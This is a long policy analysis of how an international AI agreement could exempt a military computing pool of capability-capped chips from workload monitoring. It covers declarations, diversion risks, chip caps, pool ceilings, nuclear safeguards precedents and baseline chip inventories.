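# Keeping uncapped AI chips out of an exempted defense computing pool

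## What has to be shown about a defense computing pool

Several published plans for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) rely on monitoring computing hardware. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised processors running for months, and inspectors who can see what those processors are doing can check whether a state is keeping to agreed limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty text, calls this chip-use verification, meaning methods that give insight into what is running on particular chips so that inspectors can separate permitted from prohibited activity. A plainer name is workload monitoring, where a workload is any job a chip is running.

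Military and intelligence computing would be especially hard to monitor, because few agencies would let a rival's inspectors watch their computers at work. An agreement could instead exempt this computing from monitoring if the agencies held only chips of limited capability. The computing covered by this exemption is the exempted defense pool. No government has announced an agreement with such an exemption, and none appears to be in force as of late November 2026. Any account of how compliance would be checked therefore has to draw on research proposals, chip export controls, and the history of nuclear and chemical arms control.

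### Why a military would refuse workload monitoring

To know what a computer is doing, an inspector has to see some of the work itself. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists the material that states would have to agree on sharing: model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), code, training data and logs. This material can come close to describing an armed force's plans, since it may reveal which sensors feed a system and which targets the system looks for. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that would prove compliance also makes a state less secure, or the state believes it does. They expect verification to be "dramatically harder" in military and intelligence work than elsewhere, and think very few methods would be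 workable there.

Machines could do the monitoring instead of people, but the military would then have to trust the machines. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues, in the context of domestic regulation, that a monitoring function inside a chip is at least a government-mandated security hole and at worst a backdoor for surveillance. This objection is much stronger when an adversary's government is asking for the function. There is also a technical reason for suspicion, because, as Harack and colleagues point out, nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

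Better technology may eventually make militaries less opposed to monitoring. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine military data centers that have no outside connection and release only short, verifiable statements of compliance. That is some way off. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, judge that monitoring devices, whether built into chips or attached to them, will probably remain possible to circumvent until research has progressed substantially. For states that do not trust monitoring, *The Closing Window* (2026) offers two fallbacks. They could allow full visibility into every workload or power chips down while a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off, but a military that objected to monitoring would dislike both options.

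The exemption replaces the question of what a chip is computing with the question of what kind of chip it is, and arms control has more experience with the second kind of question. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty used a neutron detector to tell apart two missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. They argue that AI has no equivalent measurement that would reveal a harmful system before it does harm. Chips, however, are physical objects, so an inspector can test them.

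Harack and colleagues note that exempting less capable hardware makes an agreement much easier to implement but leaves a significant share of AI work ungoverned, at least at first.

In a hypothetical example, Country A declares 50,000 chips of limited capability at five defense sites. Its civilian data centers hold 2,000,000 chips that exceed the limits. It also has its own chip factory, or fab.

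### What an AI chip is, and why it can be counted

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. The draft agreement's list includes graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which were built for AI. Researchers often measure a mixed stock of such chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-center chips that would have the same total computing speed.

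The line between AI chips and other chips is blurry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) borrows the criteria of the United States export controls, which look at a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the maker markets it for data centers. It also warns that people might one day pool gaming chips for large training runs. Aarne and Petrie are fairly unconcerned about the blurry line. They observe that after the United States revised its definition in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds, which suggests that the definition covered the right chips.

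Counting works for chips because they are physical objects. A chip moved to a secret site is missing from its old one, and it needs power and cooling wherever it goes. Copying a trained model to another disk leaves no such gap. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, says its main arguments for monitoring computing include that advanced AI requires it and that large installations are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

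Chip production is also concentrated in a few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that many steps in making state-of-the-art chips depend on a single company, while each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of states that controls nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This argument applies strongly to a state that imports all its chips, but less so to Country A, which could make some at home.

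A capped chip's computing speed, memory and links to other chips all stay below limits set in the agreement. An uncapped chip exceeds at least one of those limits. Speed determines how much work a chip does in a day, and memory determines how much of a model it can hold. Links matter because a large model is spread across many chips that must constantly exchange results. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) says that, at least for now, training large models needs very high bandwidth between chips. The exemption would specify the exact limits.

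A limit on each chip does not limit the whole pool, and this is the bargain's most vulnerable point. If each of Country A's capped chips ran at a quarter of the speed of an H100, the pool would total 12,500 H100-equivalents. The draft agreement covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so the pool would be about 780 times the threshold, and nobody would monitor what it did. The counterargument is that slow links would stop the military from combining the chips efficiently. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume instead that developers will be able to spread training over many separate data centers with little loss. If they are right, a cap on links would achieve much less than its drafters hoped, and the agreement would also have to limit the number of chips in the pool.

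### Correctness and completeness

To claim the exemption, Country A submits a formal declaration of which chips it holds, of what type and where. Inspectors, perhaps from an international body or the other party, then check whether the declaration is correct and complete. It is correct if everything in it is true, including that all 50,000 chips at the five sites are capped, and complete if it leaves nothing out, so that the military has no uncapped chips anywhere else.

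Evidence for correctness is no evidence for completeness. Suppose the inspectorate examines every one of the 50,000 chips and every one passes. Now compare two versions of Country A. In one, the five sites are all the military has. In the other, it also runs 20,000 uncapped chips in a sixth building that appears in no declaration. The inspection comes out the same in both, since the inspectors never went near the sixth building. In terms of odds:

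odds of a hidden stock after the inspection = odds before × (chance that all chips pass if there is a hidden stock ÷ chance that all chips pass if there is none)

The chance that the declared chips all pass inspection is one whether or not the state has a hidden stock, so the likelihood ratio is one and the odds do not change. A rival that put the probability of a hidden stock at one in five before the inspection should still put it at one in five afterward. A failed chip would have been informative, but a state with a secret site has every reason to keep its declared sites clean.

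Conversely, knowing for certain that no sixth building exists would not rule out that someone had slipped uncapped chips into the five.

Baker and colleagues divide verification along similar lines, although their subject is what chips are used for. One goal is to check that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and the other is to rule out undeclared uses, whether in known data centers, hidden ones, or large scattered collections of chips. The exemption drops the check on use inside the defense pool but keeps the search for hidden computing. That search arguably matters more than before, because the exemption creates buildings that inspectors may enter only on restricted terms.

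Completeness is also much harder to show than correctness. The inspectorate can test correctness against a finite list, but completeness is a claim about every building in the country. Aarne and Petrie concede that it would be quite difficult to prove conclusively that no secret government data centers exist, especially because a government may be able to make companies under its jurisdiction falsify their records. They still think checks could reduce the amount of computing left unaccounted for to a level comparable with minor sources such as consumer chips. This suggests a more modest target than proof. The parties would agree on a quantity of concern, meaning the number of hidden uncapped chips that the checks must be able to detect, and design the checks around it.

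### Three ways the condition can fail

A military that wants uncapped chips outside the pool can get them from old stock, from a domestic fab or from civilian owners.

Old stock means chips that the military, or someone acting for it, acquired before the agreement took effect. No registry tracked them at the time. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' sales records and any government registries. They expect high coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most data-center chips and already keep records for export controls. This argument is good for commercial holders, but less reassuring for a defense ministry that bought chips through intermediaries years ago to keep the purchases secret.

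If a state imports all its chips, a foreign government can compare the state's declaration with the suppliers' sales records. New chips from Country A's own fab never cross a border, so the records of them are in Country A. Aarne and Petrie list secret manufacture among the main ways to get around an agreement, and they suggest random inspections of production lines and a register of chipmaking machines.

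Diversion from civilian stocks is the movement of a chip, or of its use, from a declared purpose or place to an undeclared one. This route is tempting because Country A has 40 uncapped civilian chips for every chip in its defense pool. If an uncapped chip does the work of four capped ones, the military could double its computing by taking 12,500 of them, about 0.6 percent of the civilian total. Some loss is normal in any large stock, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could let chips "go missing" into a secret data center and plausibly deny it, as long as some chips really do go missing. If 1 percent of Country A's civilian chips broke or vanished innocently each year, diverted chips could be hidden among the 20,000 losses.

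A military could use civilian chips without moving them, by renting time on the machines through a front company. Every chip would still be where the registry lists it.

### What governments had in place by late 2026

The nearest practice in force is export control. The United States restricts sales of powerful AI chips to China and some other countries, partly to keep them from military-intelligence users, a concern that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats as central. These controls are imposed from outside on a buyer who may not cooperate, and they check little after the sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they depend on the ability to verify end use, detect diversion through third countries and stop buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide none of these abilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing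 Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds similar problems with licences for sales to China. The seller must identify and document downstream users, but chips can change hands after import, shell companies can hide the real owner, and China's policy of merging civilian and military development makes it hard to draw the distinction between civilian and military users that the licence depends on.

US-China diplomacy had not covered military chip holdings. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on September 24 that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during their trade talks. Two days later, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported a standing dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation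 On AI* (2026) commit the two sides to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. Experts interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect talks on comprehensive governance.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue covered warnings about serious incidents and shared practice in testing models, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement concerns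 command, so inspectors would have nothing to count. Even in the nuclear field, the trend was away from verified limits, as New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

### The order of the work

If two states wanted such an exemption, they would have to write the rule first, because nobody can tell capped chips from uncapped ones until the text sets the limits. The next step would be a count of existing chips, to give later records a starting total. From then on, a registry would record each chip's identity, type, holder and transfers. For chips bound for the defense sites, it would also need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each chip from manufacture to destruction. Monitoring of fabs would have to begin no later than the count, or chips made between the two would be missing from both. The civilian stock would need monitoring over the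 same period, both for chips that leave it and for military customers who rent chips in it.

A state can falsify the records that all of this produces, so inspectors would test a sample of the chips at the five defense sites. They would do this under managed access, meaning agreed restrictions that hide secrets unrelated to compliance. Inspectors and their governments' intelligence services would also search for undeclared sites. Discrepancies are bound to turn up. If inspectors cannot find 300 chips that the registry places at a defense site, the cause might be a clerical error, a theft or the start of a hidden cluster, and someone has to decide which explanation to act on.

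## Writing an exemption that can be checked

Inspectors can check a rule only against things they can observe. With access, they can confirm a building's address or measure a chip's speed, but they can't see whether a computer is "for defense". Drafters therefore have to define the exemption by facts such as location and chip speed, though the military will often like the easiest version to check less.

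### Which computers are in the pool

The text could define the exempted defense pool by who owns the chips, who operates them, what they do or where they are.

An exemption defined by ownership is easy to write, and inspectors could compare a ministry's declaration with sales records. However, armed forces leave much of their computing to contractors. If the pool included only chips the ministry owned, a contractor could fill its own building with uncapped chips and run classified work there. Those chips would be outside the pool, so the cap would not apply. In theory the civilian monitoring rules would cover them, but the contractor would refuse to admit inspectors on grounds of secrecy, and the agreement would have no provision for handling the refusal.

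Defining the exempted pool by who operates the chips would include contractors, but the boundary would then depend on contracts. Suppose a company owns a cluster and employs the technicians, while an intelligence agency decides what runs on it. Lawyers could call either one the operator, and inspectors would have to read classified contracts to judge for themselves.

Defining the exemption by use comes closest to what the drafters mean, but it is the hardest definition to check. Inspectors could confirm that a computer does military work only by looking at the work, and the exemption exists to keep them from seeing it. A state could also exempt any commercial data center by giving it some military work.

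A list of sites works better. Every AI chip inside the fence of a listed site would belong to the pool and have to be capped, whoever owned it. Workload monitoring would apply to all other AI chips, including those the army owned or rented time on from a commercial cloud. A contractor would have to either get its site listed and use only capped chips there, or let inspectors see its workloads. Ships, aircraft and vehicles also carry chips but have no fixed address, so the exemption would need a separate allowance for those chips, which inspectors could count at the depots where crews install them.

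The bigger obstacle is that a list of sites would reveal to a rival where the computers are. Harack and colleagues expect militaries to tolerate only very coarse checks on the location of their chips. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a precedent for sharing more detail. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet strategic nuclear arms, the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for all declared strategic arms through a classified agreement. Country A could give the inspectorate its list of five sites on the same terms and keep it from the public. The precedent is a little weaker for chips, because satellites could already see missile silos but can't see a room of chips inside an intelligence headquarters.

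The list should also be short. The draft agreement forbids states from spreading chips across so many places that nobody could monitor them all, and a similar clause would suit the pool.

For facilities that matter to national security, that draft offers lighter checks rather than an exemption. The checks are more automated and allow foreign inspectors less physical access, but they still require proof that nobody is using the chips for dangerous AI work. According to the draft, even this unequal treatment could weaken the agreement if other parties thought it unfair. An exemption from workload monitoring is a larger privilege, so other parties will want to know exactly what the military gives up in return.

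### Capping the chip

Computing speed is the natural place to start. The usual measure is total processing performance, which United States export controls also use:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula multiplies by 2 because this counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so including the bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score by quoting a different precision. The formula also ignores the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, which can double their advertised speed.

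An Nvidia H100 performs 494.5 trillion such operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market when American rules barred it from selling the H100 there. The H20 performs about 74 trillion, which gives 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. If the agreement set its cap just above the H20, about seven capped chips would match one H100 (15,824 ÷ 2,368 is 6.7).

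A limit on speed alone is not enough. The H20 is much slower than the H100 but has more fast memory, 96 gigabytes against 80. The draft agreement applies its monitoring to any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory, so 107 H20s would cross the speed limit but only 14 would cross the memory limit. The drafters consider speed the more important measure, and they added the memory limit to prevent people from training models on many small clusters that each stay under the speed limit. A defense pool also needs a memory limit because a military would probably use more of its computing to run models than to train them, and running a model depends heavily on how much of it fits in memory and how quickly the chip can read it.

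The exemption also has to define what counts as one chip. If the cap applied to each piece of silicon, a manufacturer could mount four capped pieces in one package, join them with very fast connections and sell the result as four capped chips. American export controls address this partly through performance density, which divides a chip's performance by its area, so they also cover small, powerful pieces. A simpler rule for the pool would apply the cap to the whole package, or to any group of chips on the same circuit board.

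### Limiting the pool as well as the chip

At a quarter of an H100's speed, Country A's 50,000 capped chips came to 12,500 H100-equivalents. If they were H20s, they would still total about 7,500. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Its drafters estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that limit, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and half of the chips' full speed. On the same assumptions, 12,500 H100-equivalents would need about 22 hours, if the chips could work together efficiently.

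Drafters could try to stop the chips from working together. Harack and colleagues describe a "fixed set" rule, under which a chip may exchange data quickly only with a specific, limited group of other chips. Manufacturers could build the restriction into the chip, or operators could wire a few dozen chips into a pod whose only outside connection is one slow network link. A rival checking this would learn almost nothing about the work in the pod, which makes the rule attractive for military sites.

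Drawing on calculations in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Harack and colleagues suggest that links between pods might have to be limited to about 1 megabit per second to withstand reasonable advances in distributed training. One of the draft agreement's tests for a cluster is whether its machines are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is 25,000 times faster. A 100-gigabyte model loads in 32 seconds at 25 gigabits per second but takes more than nine days at 1 megabit per second, so staff would have to carry models in on disks.

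Even that might be tolerable for a military that already isolates its classified networks. The greater difficulty is that a technician can undo the arrangement by connecting a cable. Harack and colleagues conclude that the wiring would need comprehensive monitoring, the kind of permanent presence the exemption was meant to spare the military. They also doubt that such blunt measures could ever truly ban very large models.

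Their report also discusses chip-density controls, which limit how many chips may stand in one place. Inspectors could enforce such limits in person, or chips could report their own location. These controls are a poor fit for a defense pool because militaries would resist precise location reports, and spreading out the chips would turn a short list of sites into a long one. Harack and colleagues point out that advances in distributed training would also make the spacing matter less.

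A ceiling on the whole pool is easier to check. The exemption could allow Country A no more than 12,500 H100-equivalents across all its defense sites. Inspectors would need only the number and type of chips, which the declaration already contains. The limit would hold however well the chips communicated. But the military would reveal the scale of its computing, and two states with armed forces of different sizes would argue over whether equal ceilings were fair.

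Even with a ceiling, anyone who grants the exemption accepts that the pool could be used to break the training rules undetected, and the ceiling determines how badly. Keeping the pool two years away from 10^24 operations would require a ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents, or 64 of Country A's chips, and no large military would sign that. Slow links would lengthen the time further, so drafters who worry about secret training should ask for both a ceiling and slow links.

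### How many hidden chips should count

The smaller the quantity of concern, the more chips inspectors have to sample and the more buildings they have to rule out.

The nearest model is the "significant quantity" used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs. It is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also sets a target time for detecting the loss of a significant quantity, which is about a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium because a state could quickly turn either into a weapon. Some physicists have long argued that 8 kilograms is too high, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6, but everyone agrees that a physical threshold exists.

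According to the draft agreement, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so published thresholds vary enormously. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give no threshold. Three of the others, including *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), limit how fast a cluster may run. The table below converts these limits to H100-equivalents, using the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers.

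| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Ban starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | 16 | none on speed alone |
| *A Narrow Path* | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |

These numbers set the point at which known computing should come under supervision. A quantity of concern applies instead to hidden computing, and it is useless if nobody could find a stock of that size.

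For Country A, 10,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable target. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts and that searchers can still mostly detect it, while detection gets much worse at smaller sizes. A target of 100 would commit the inspectorate to a search it could not carry out. The other parties also already tolerate 12,500 H100-equivalents of unmonitored computing in the pool, so it would be odd to treat a hidden stock of 16 as a grave breach. A hidden 10,000 would add 80 percent to what the military openly has, and probably more in practice, because uncapped chips have fast links and would work together better than capped ones.

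Whether 10,000 is also safe depends on which proposal's limit one accepts. On the assumptions used above, a hidden cluster of that size would pass the draft agreement's 10^24 limit in about 28 hours, but would need more than three years to reach 10^27, the limit in both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. Someone who accepts the stricter limit should conclude that the exemption is a bad idea, since a smaller quantity of concern could not be checked in practice.

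The figure has two further weaknesses. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their estimate of what searchers can find rests on a single open analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that deliberately hides a facility, as a hostile Country A would, may be able to conceal one of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. Algorithms are also improving. The draft agreement cites a historical trend in which the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, 3,300 H100-equivalents could do next year what 10,000 can do now, and 1,100 could do it the year after. The inspectorate's ability to find small sites would not improve nearly that fast.

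The text should state the figure in H100-equivalents, because a military could stay below a limit on the number of chips by hiding fewer, faster ones. For example, 2,500 chips that each ran four times as fast as an H100 would do the same work as 10,000 H100s.

### Entering, leaving and changing the cap

The best time to test a chip is before it enters a defense site, when it is still an ordinary commercial product with nothing secret on it and inspectors can examine it as closely as they like. Once it is installed in a classified system, inspectors have to negotiate every measurement. The draft agreement would require 14 days' notice and prior approval for any transfer of AI chips, and would let inspectors watch. A rule for the pool could add that no chip enters until inspectors have confirmed its type. Emergencies need an exception, and the draft has one for transfers made for safety or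 security reasons, with notice as soon as practicable and verification afterward. Drafters should limit how many chips a state may move this way, or a military could declare emergencies to avoid inspection before transfer.

Exit rules matter because a chip removed from the inventory may still be running. Under the draft agreement, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until inspectors have overseen its destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from it without permission. The limit on salvage matters especially for the pool because high-bandwidth memory from a scrapped H20 might be reused in an uncapped chip. A military will often want to destroy old chips anyway, in case data remains in their storage, so it has less reason to object to these rules than to most others. Capped chips that the military sells instead should go straight into civilian monitoring.

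Changing the cap is harder because there is pressure in both directions. Better algorithms make a given chip more dangerous, which argues for a lower cap. But commercial chips keep getting faster, and a military whose hardware falls years behind the civilian market will demand a higher one. A cap written as a fraction of the best chip on sale would rise automatically whenever Nvidia released a faster chip, so it is safer to write fixed numbers and require a decision to change them.

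In the draft agreement, the head of the technical body may change certain thresholds immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. If a chip cap followed the same procedure, both militaries would have to agree before either had to give up hardware, so the initial numbers would probably last for a long time. It would be wise to set them lower than seems necessary in the first year.

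If the parties lowered the cap, some chips already in the pool would exceed it and count as uncapped. The text needs a phase-out period, perhaps two years, with a separate count of the old chips until they are gone. Harack and colleagues warn that some hardware arrangements are difficult to change once a threshold moves, and recommend provisions for rapid revision. Raising the cap is less risky if the ceiling on the whole pool stays the same, because the military would then have to run fewer chips. But fewer, faster chips are easier to combine for training, so some risk would remain.

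### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

Nuclear arms control already has an exemption for military use. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear material. The treaty bans them from acquiring nuclear weapons but allows other military uses, such as submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the agency's standard safeguards agreement (Article 14 in individual states' agreements) lets a state take material out of normal safeguards for such a use.

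Drafters of a chip exemption could copy the paragraph's conditions. The state must promise not to make weapons with the material, and it must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of what it has withdrawn. Normal safeguards resume once the material returns to peaceful use. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it. Under similar conditions for chips, the other parties would know how large the pool is and what type of chip it holds, without learning what the chips do.

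More than fifty years after the agency adopted the standard text, no state has concluded an arrangement under it. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*, Australia and Brazil were both still in talks with the agency in November 2026, and South Korea had held its first technical consultation in October. In November 2024, the IAEA (2024) listed the open questions in the Australian talks as the circumstances in which the arrangement would apply, how long it would last, and when normal safeguards would resume for material coming out of military use.

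Australia's and South Korea's plans for nuclear-powered submarines illustrate two ways to limit leakage, which are sealing the fuel in and using fuel less suited to weapons. Australia expects to acquire its submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States, whose naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium. For the submarines it builds at home, Australia would receive complete, welded power units (IAEA, 2023). Nobody could remove the fuel without cutting a unit open, so a count of intact units is good evidence that the fuel is still there. South Korea plans to build its own reactors and make its own fuel, which would leave fewer barriers around the material. But it would use imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent, well short of the 90 percent or more typical of weapons.

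The chip exemption follows the South Korean approach, since a capped chip is a weaker version of the forbidden item. It could also borrow from the Australian approach by having a supplier deliver capped chips in sealed racks that inspectors have already tested, so that later visits would only have to check the seals. Country A's own fab makes this more difficult, just as domestic fuel production makes South Korea a harder case than Australia. Chips, like fuel, are most exposed to diversion between the factory and the sealed unit, so the exemption should cover chips only once they are inside the defense site's fence.

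The AUKUS governments say that little will escape inspection. In *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion AUKUS update to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), Britain told the agency's governing board that inspectors would still verify that Australia had diverted no material, misused no facility and hidden no nuclear activity. But Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, argues that exempting naval fuel creates a two-tier system that breaches the principle of equal treatment. InDepthNews' *IAEA Safeguards the Continuing Challenge of Nuclear Submarines* calls the provision a "loophole" or "grey area". The charge of unequal treatment would also apply to a chip exemption that only large military powers could use. Offering every party the same cap and a ceiling set by a published rule would partly answer this charge.

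Much of the recent dispute is about who gets to approve an arrangement. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reported that at the November 18 board meeting, China's ambassador argued that the board and all member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's fuel, while the United States maintained that the agency already has authority to negotiate. Britain, speaking for the AUKUS partners in September, said that a finished Australian arrangement would go to the board for "appropriate action", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). That phrase does not settle whether the board could reject the arrangement. The drafters of paragraph 14 left this open, and states are now arguing about it with particular submarines in mind. A chip agreement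 should name the body that approves a defense pool, and the majority required, before anyone applies.

### India's list of reactors

India never joined the NPT and has nuclear weapons. As part of a nuclear deal with the United States, it published a separation plan in 2006 that divided its nuclear program by facility. Fourteen of the 22 power reactors it was running or building would come under IAEA safeguards in stages by 2014. The other eight would stay outside, along with the fast breeder program and the reactors that made plutonium for weapons. In return, India gained access to foreign reactors and fuel after the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to its export rules in 2008.

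India's plan drew the boundary by site, so everyone could see which reactors were on which list, and India could not use safeguarded material for weapons. At plants that handled both civilian and military material, the plan provided for safeguards only while civilian material was present, so they depended heavily on correct records of what came in and went out. A chip exemption should avoid shared sites entirely, and allowing only capped chips at exempt sites would do so.

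Critics of the U.S.-India nuclear deal, including the physicists Zia Mian and M. V. Ramana, objected that it could help India's weapons program even if no material moved from the civilian side to the military side. India was short of uranium, and importing fuel for its civilian reactors would let it reserve more of its own uranium for military use. The same substitution could happen with chips. If Country A moved its army's payroll, logistics and other unclassified computing onto civilian machines, it could use the whole defense pool for its most sensitive work without moving any chips. A ceiling on the pool's size limits this effect but cannot prevent it.

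India also kept the sole right to decide whether a future reactor was civilian. An equivalent clause would let Country A add a sixth defense site on its own authority and remove the building from workload monitoring. Adding a site should require notice, an inspection while the building is still empty, and room under the existing ceiling.

The plan set no limit on what India could do in the eight reactors outside safeguards, so the IAEA had nothing to verify there. The chip exemption does set a limit inside military facilities, so its inspectors would need access to them.

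## Counting the chips that existed before the agreement

The registry's starting total comes from a baseline inventory, which lists the type, holder and location of every AI chip in Country A on one date. If the military keeps uncapped chips off that list, later checks that rely on records will miss them.

The nuclear record shows how much verification depends on a complete initial inventory. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. The same safeguards repeatedly failed to find facilities that states had never declared.

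### The cut-off date and the first declaration

The agreement has to set a cut-off date. Every chip that exists on that date belongs in the baseline, and every later chip goes into the registry when someone makes or imports it.

Chips in transit complicate the count. *AI Chip Owners*, from the research group Epoch AI's public data on AI computing, explains that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Installing the finished machines can take weeks or months more. If Country A bought a million chips a year, about 83,000 would arrive each month, about eight times the 10,000 chips that inspectors are trying to detect. A workable rule is that whoever physically holds a chip at midnight on the cut-off date declares it, while suppliers separately report anything they have shipped but not delivered.

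*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives each party 120 days from entry into force to find all its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, count them and bring them into declared facilities. By the same deadline, the party must submit a register listing each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, the hardware that connects them, and serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days. The definition of a cluster includes any set of chips in one place, so chips boxed in a warehouse seem to count.

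The drafters' timetable is slower than their deadline. They expect authorities to start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of between 16 and 100 would take up to two years. Starting with the largest clusters makes sense for civilian chips, because a few facilities hold most of them. It suits a defense pool less well, since an army could split 10,000 uncapped chips among 112 rooms of about 90 each and expect no search until after day 100. There is also little reason to give an army the 16-chip allowance, which exists mainly to spare hobbyists. The agreement could require military sites to declare every AI chip from the start.

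Baker describes a hypothetical scheme that would make the first declaration easier to check. Chips suitable for data centers would be allowed only in a production facility, a data center, a storage site or a destruction site, or in transit between these for a limited time. If inspectors found a crate of these chips in a barracks, that would be a violation regardless of the purpose the army gave.

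### How many chips there should be

Inspectors need to compare the declaration with a number that Country A did not write. They can estimate one by adding up the chips that entered the country's stock and subtracting those that left it:

produced + imported − exported − destroyed − declared = unaccounted for

The table below shows a made-up balance for Country A's uncapped chips.

| Item | Chips | Best evidence |
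|---|---|---|
| Produced | 150,000 | The domestic fab's records |
| Imported | + 2,050,000 | Foreign suppliers' sales records |
| Exported | − 60,000 | Customs records on both sides |
| Destroyed | − 100,000 | Owners' and scrap dealers' records |
| Declared | − 2,000,000 | Country A's declaration |
| Unaccounted for | 40,000 | |

The gap of 40,000 is four times the quantity of concern, but it doesn't show that the army has the chips. Owners may have thrown away broken chips without a receipt. A gap of zero would not clear the army either, since chips smuggled in would be missing from the import line. Inspectors should also draw up a separate balance for each model of chip, because otherwise a surplus of one model could hide a shortage of another.

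A 1 percent error on 2,000,000 chips is 20,000, twice the quantity of concern. The problem is worse than that comparison suggests, because inspectors also have to avoid false alarms. Suppose that the balance has a standard error of 20,000, and that inspectors raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.65 standard errors. This limits false alarms to about one in twenty. For the alarm to go off 19 times in 20 when chips really are missing, the true shortfall must be another 1.65 standard errors larger:

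smallest shortfall reliably detected ≈ 3.3 × standard error

With a standard error of 1 percent, the smallest discrepancy inspectors could reliably detect is 66,000 chips. To detect a discrepancy of 10,000, they would have to reduce the standard error to about 3,000 chips, or 0.15 percent of the stock.

Counting the chips that existed before the agreement isn't hopeless, because chips are easier to count than uranium. A nuclear accountant weighs and samples powders and gases, and every measurement adds some error. Chips are counted in whole numbers and usually have serial numbers, so mistakes come mainly from missing or false records. The formula also assumes that errors are random, whereas a state that writes its own destruction records can choose the direction of the errors.

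Sales records are the best evidence for imports. The draft agreement calls for collecting several years of them from chip makers and server companies. Its drafters expect that even classified programs bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, and they suggest that foreign inspectors could spot-check samples instead of reading everything. The records are strongest for the first sale and get weaker each time a chip changes hands.

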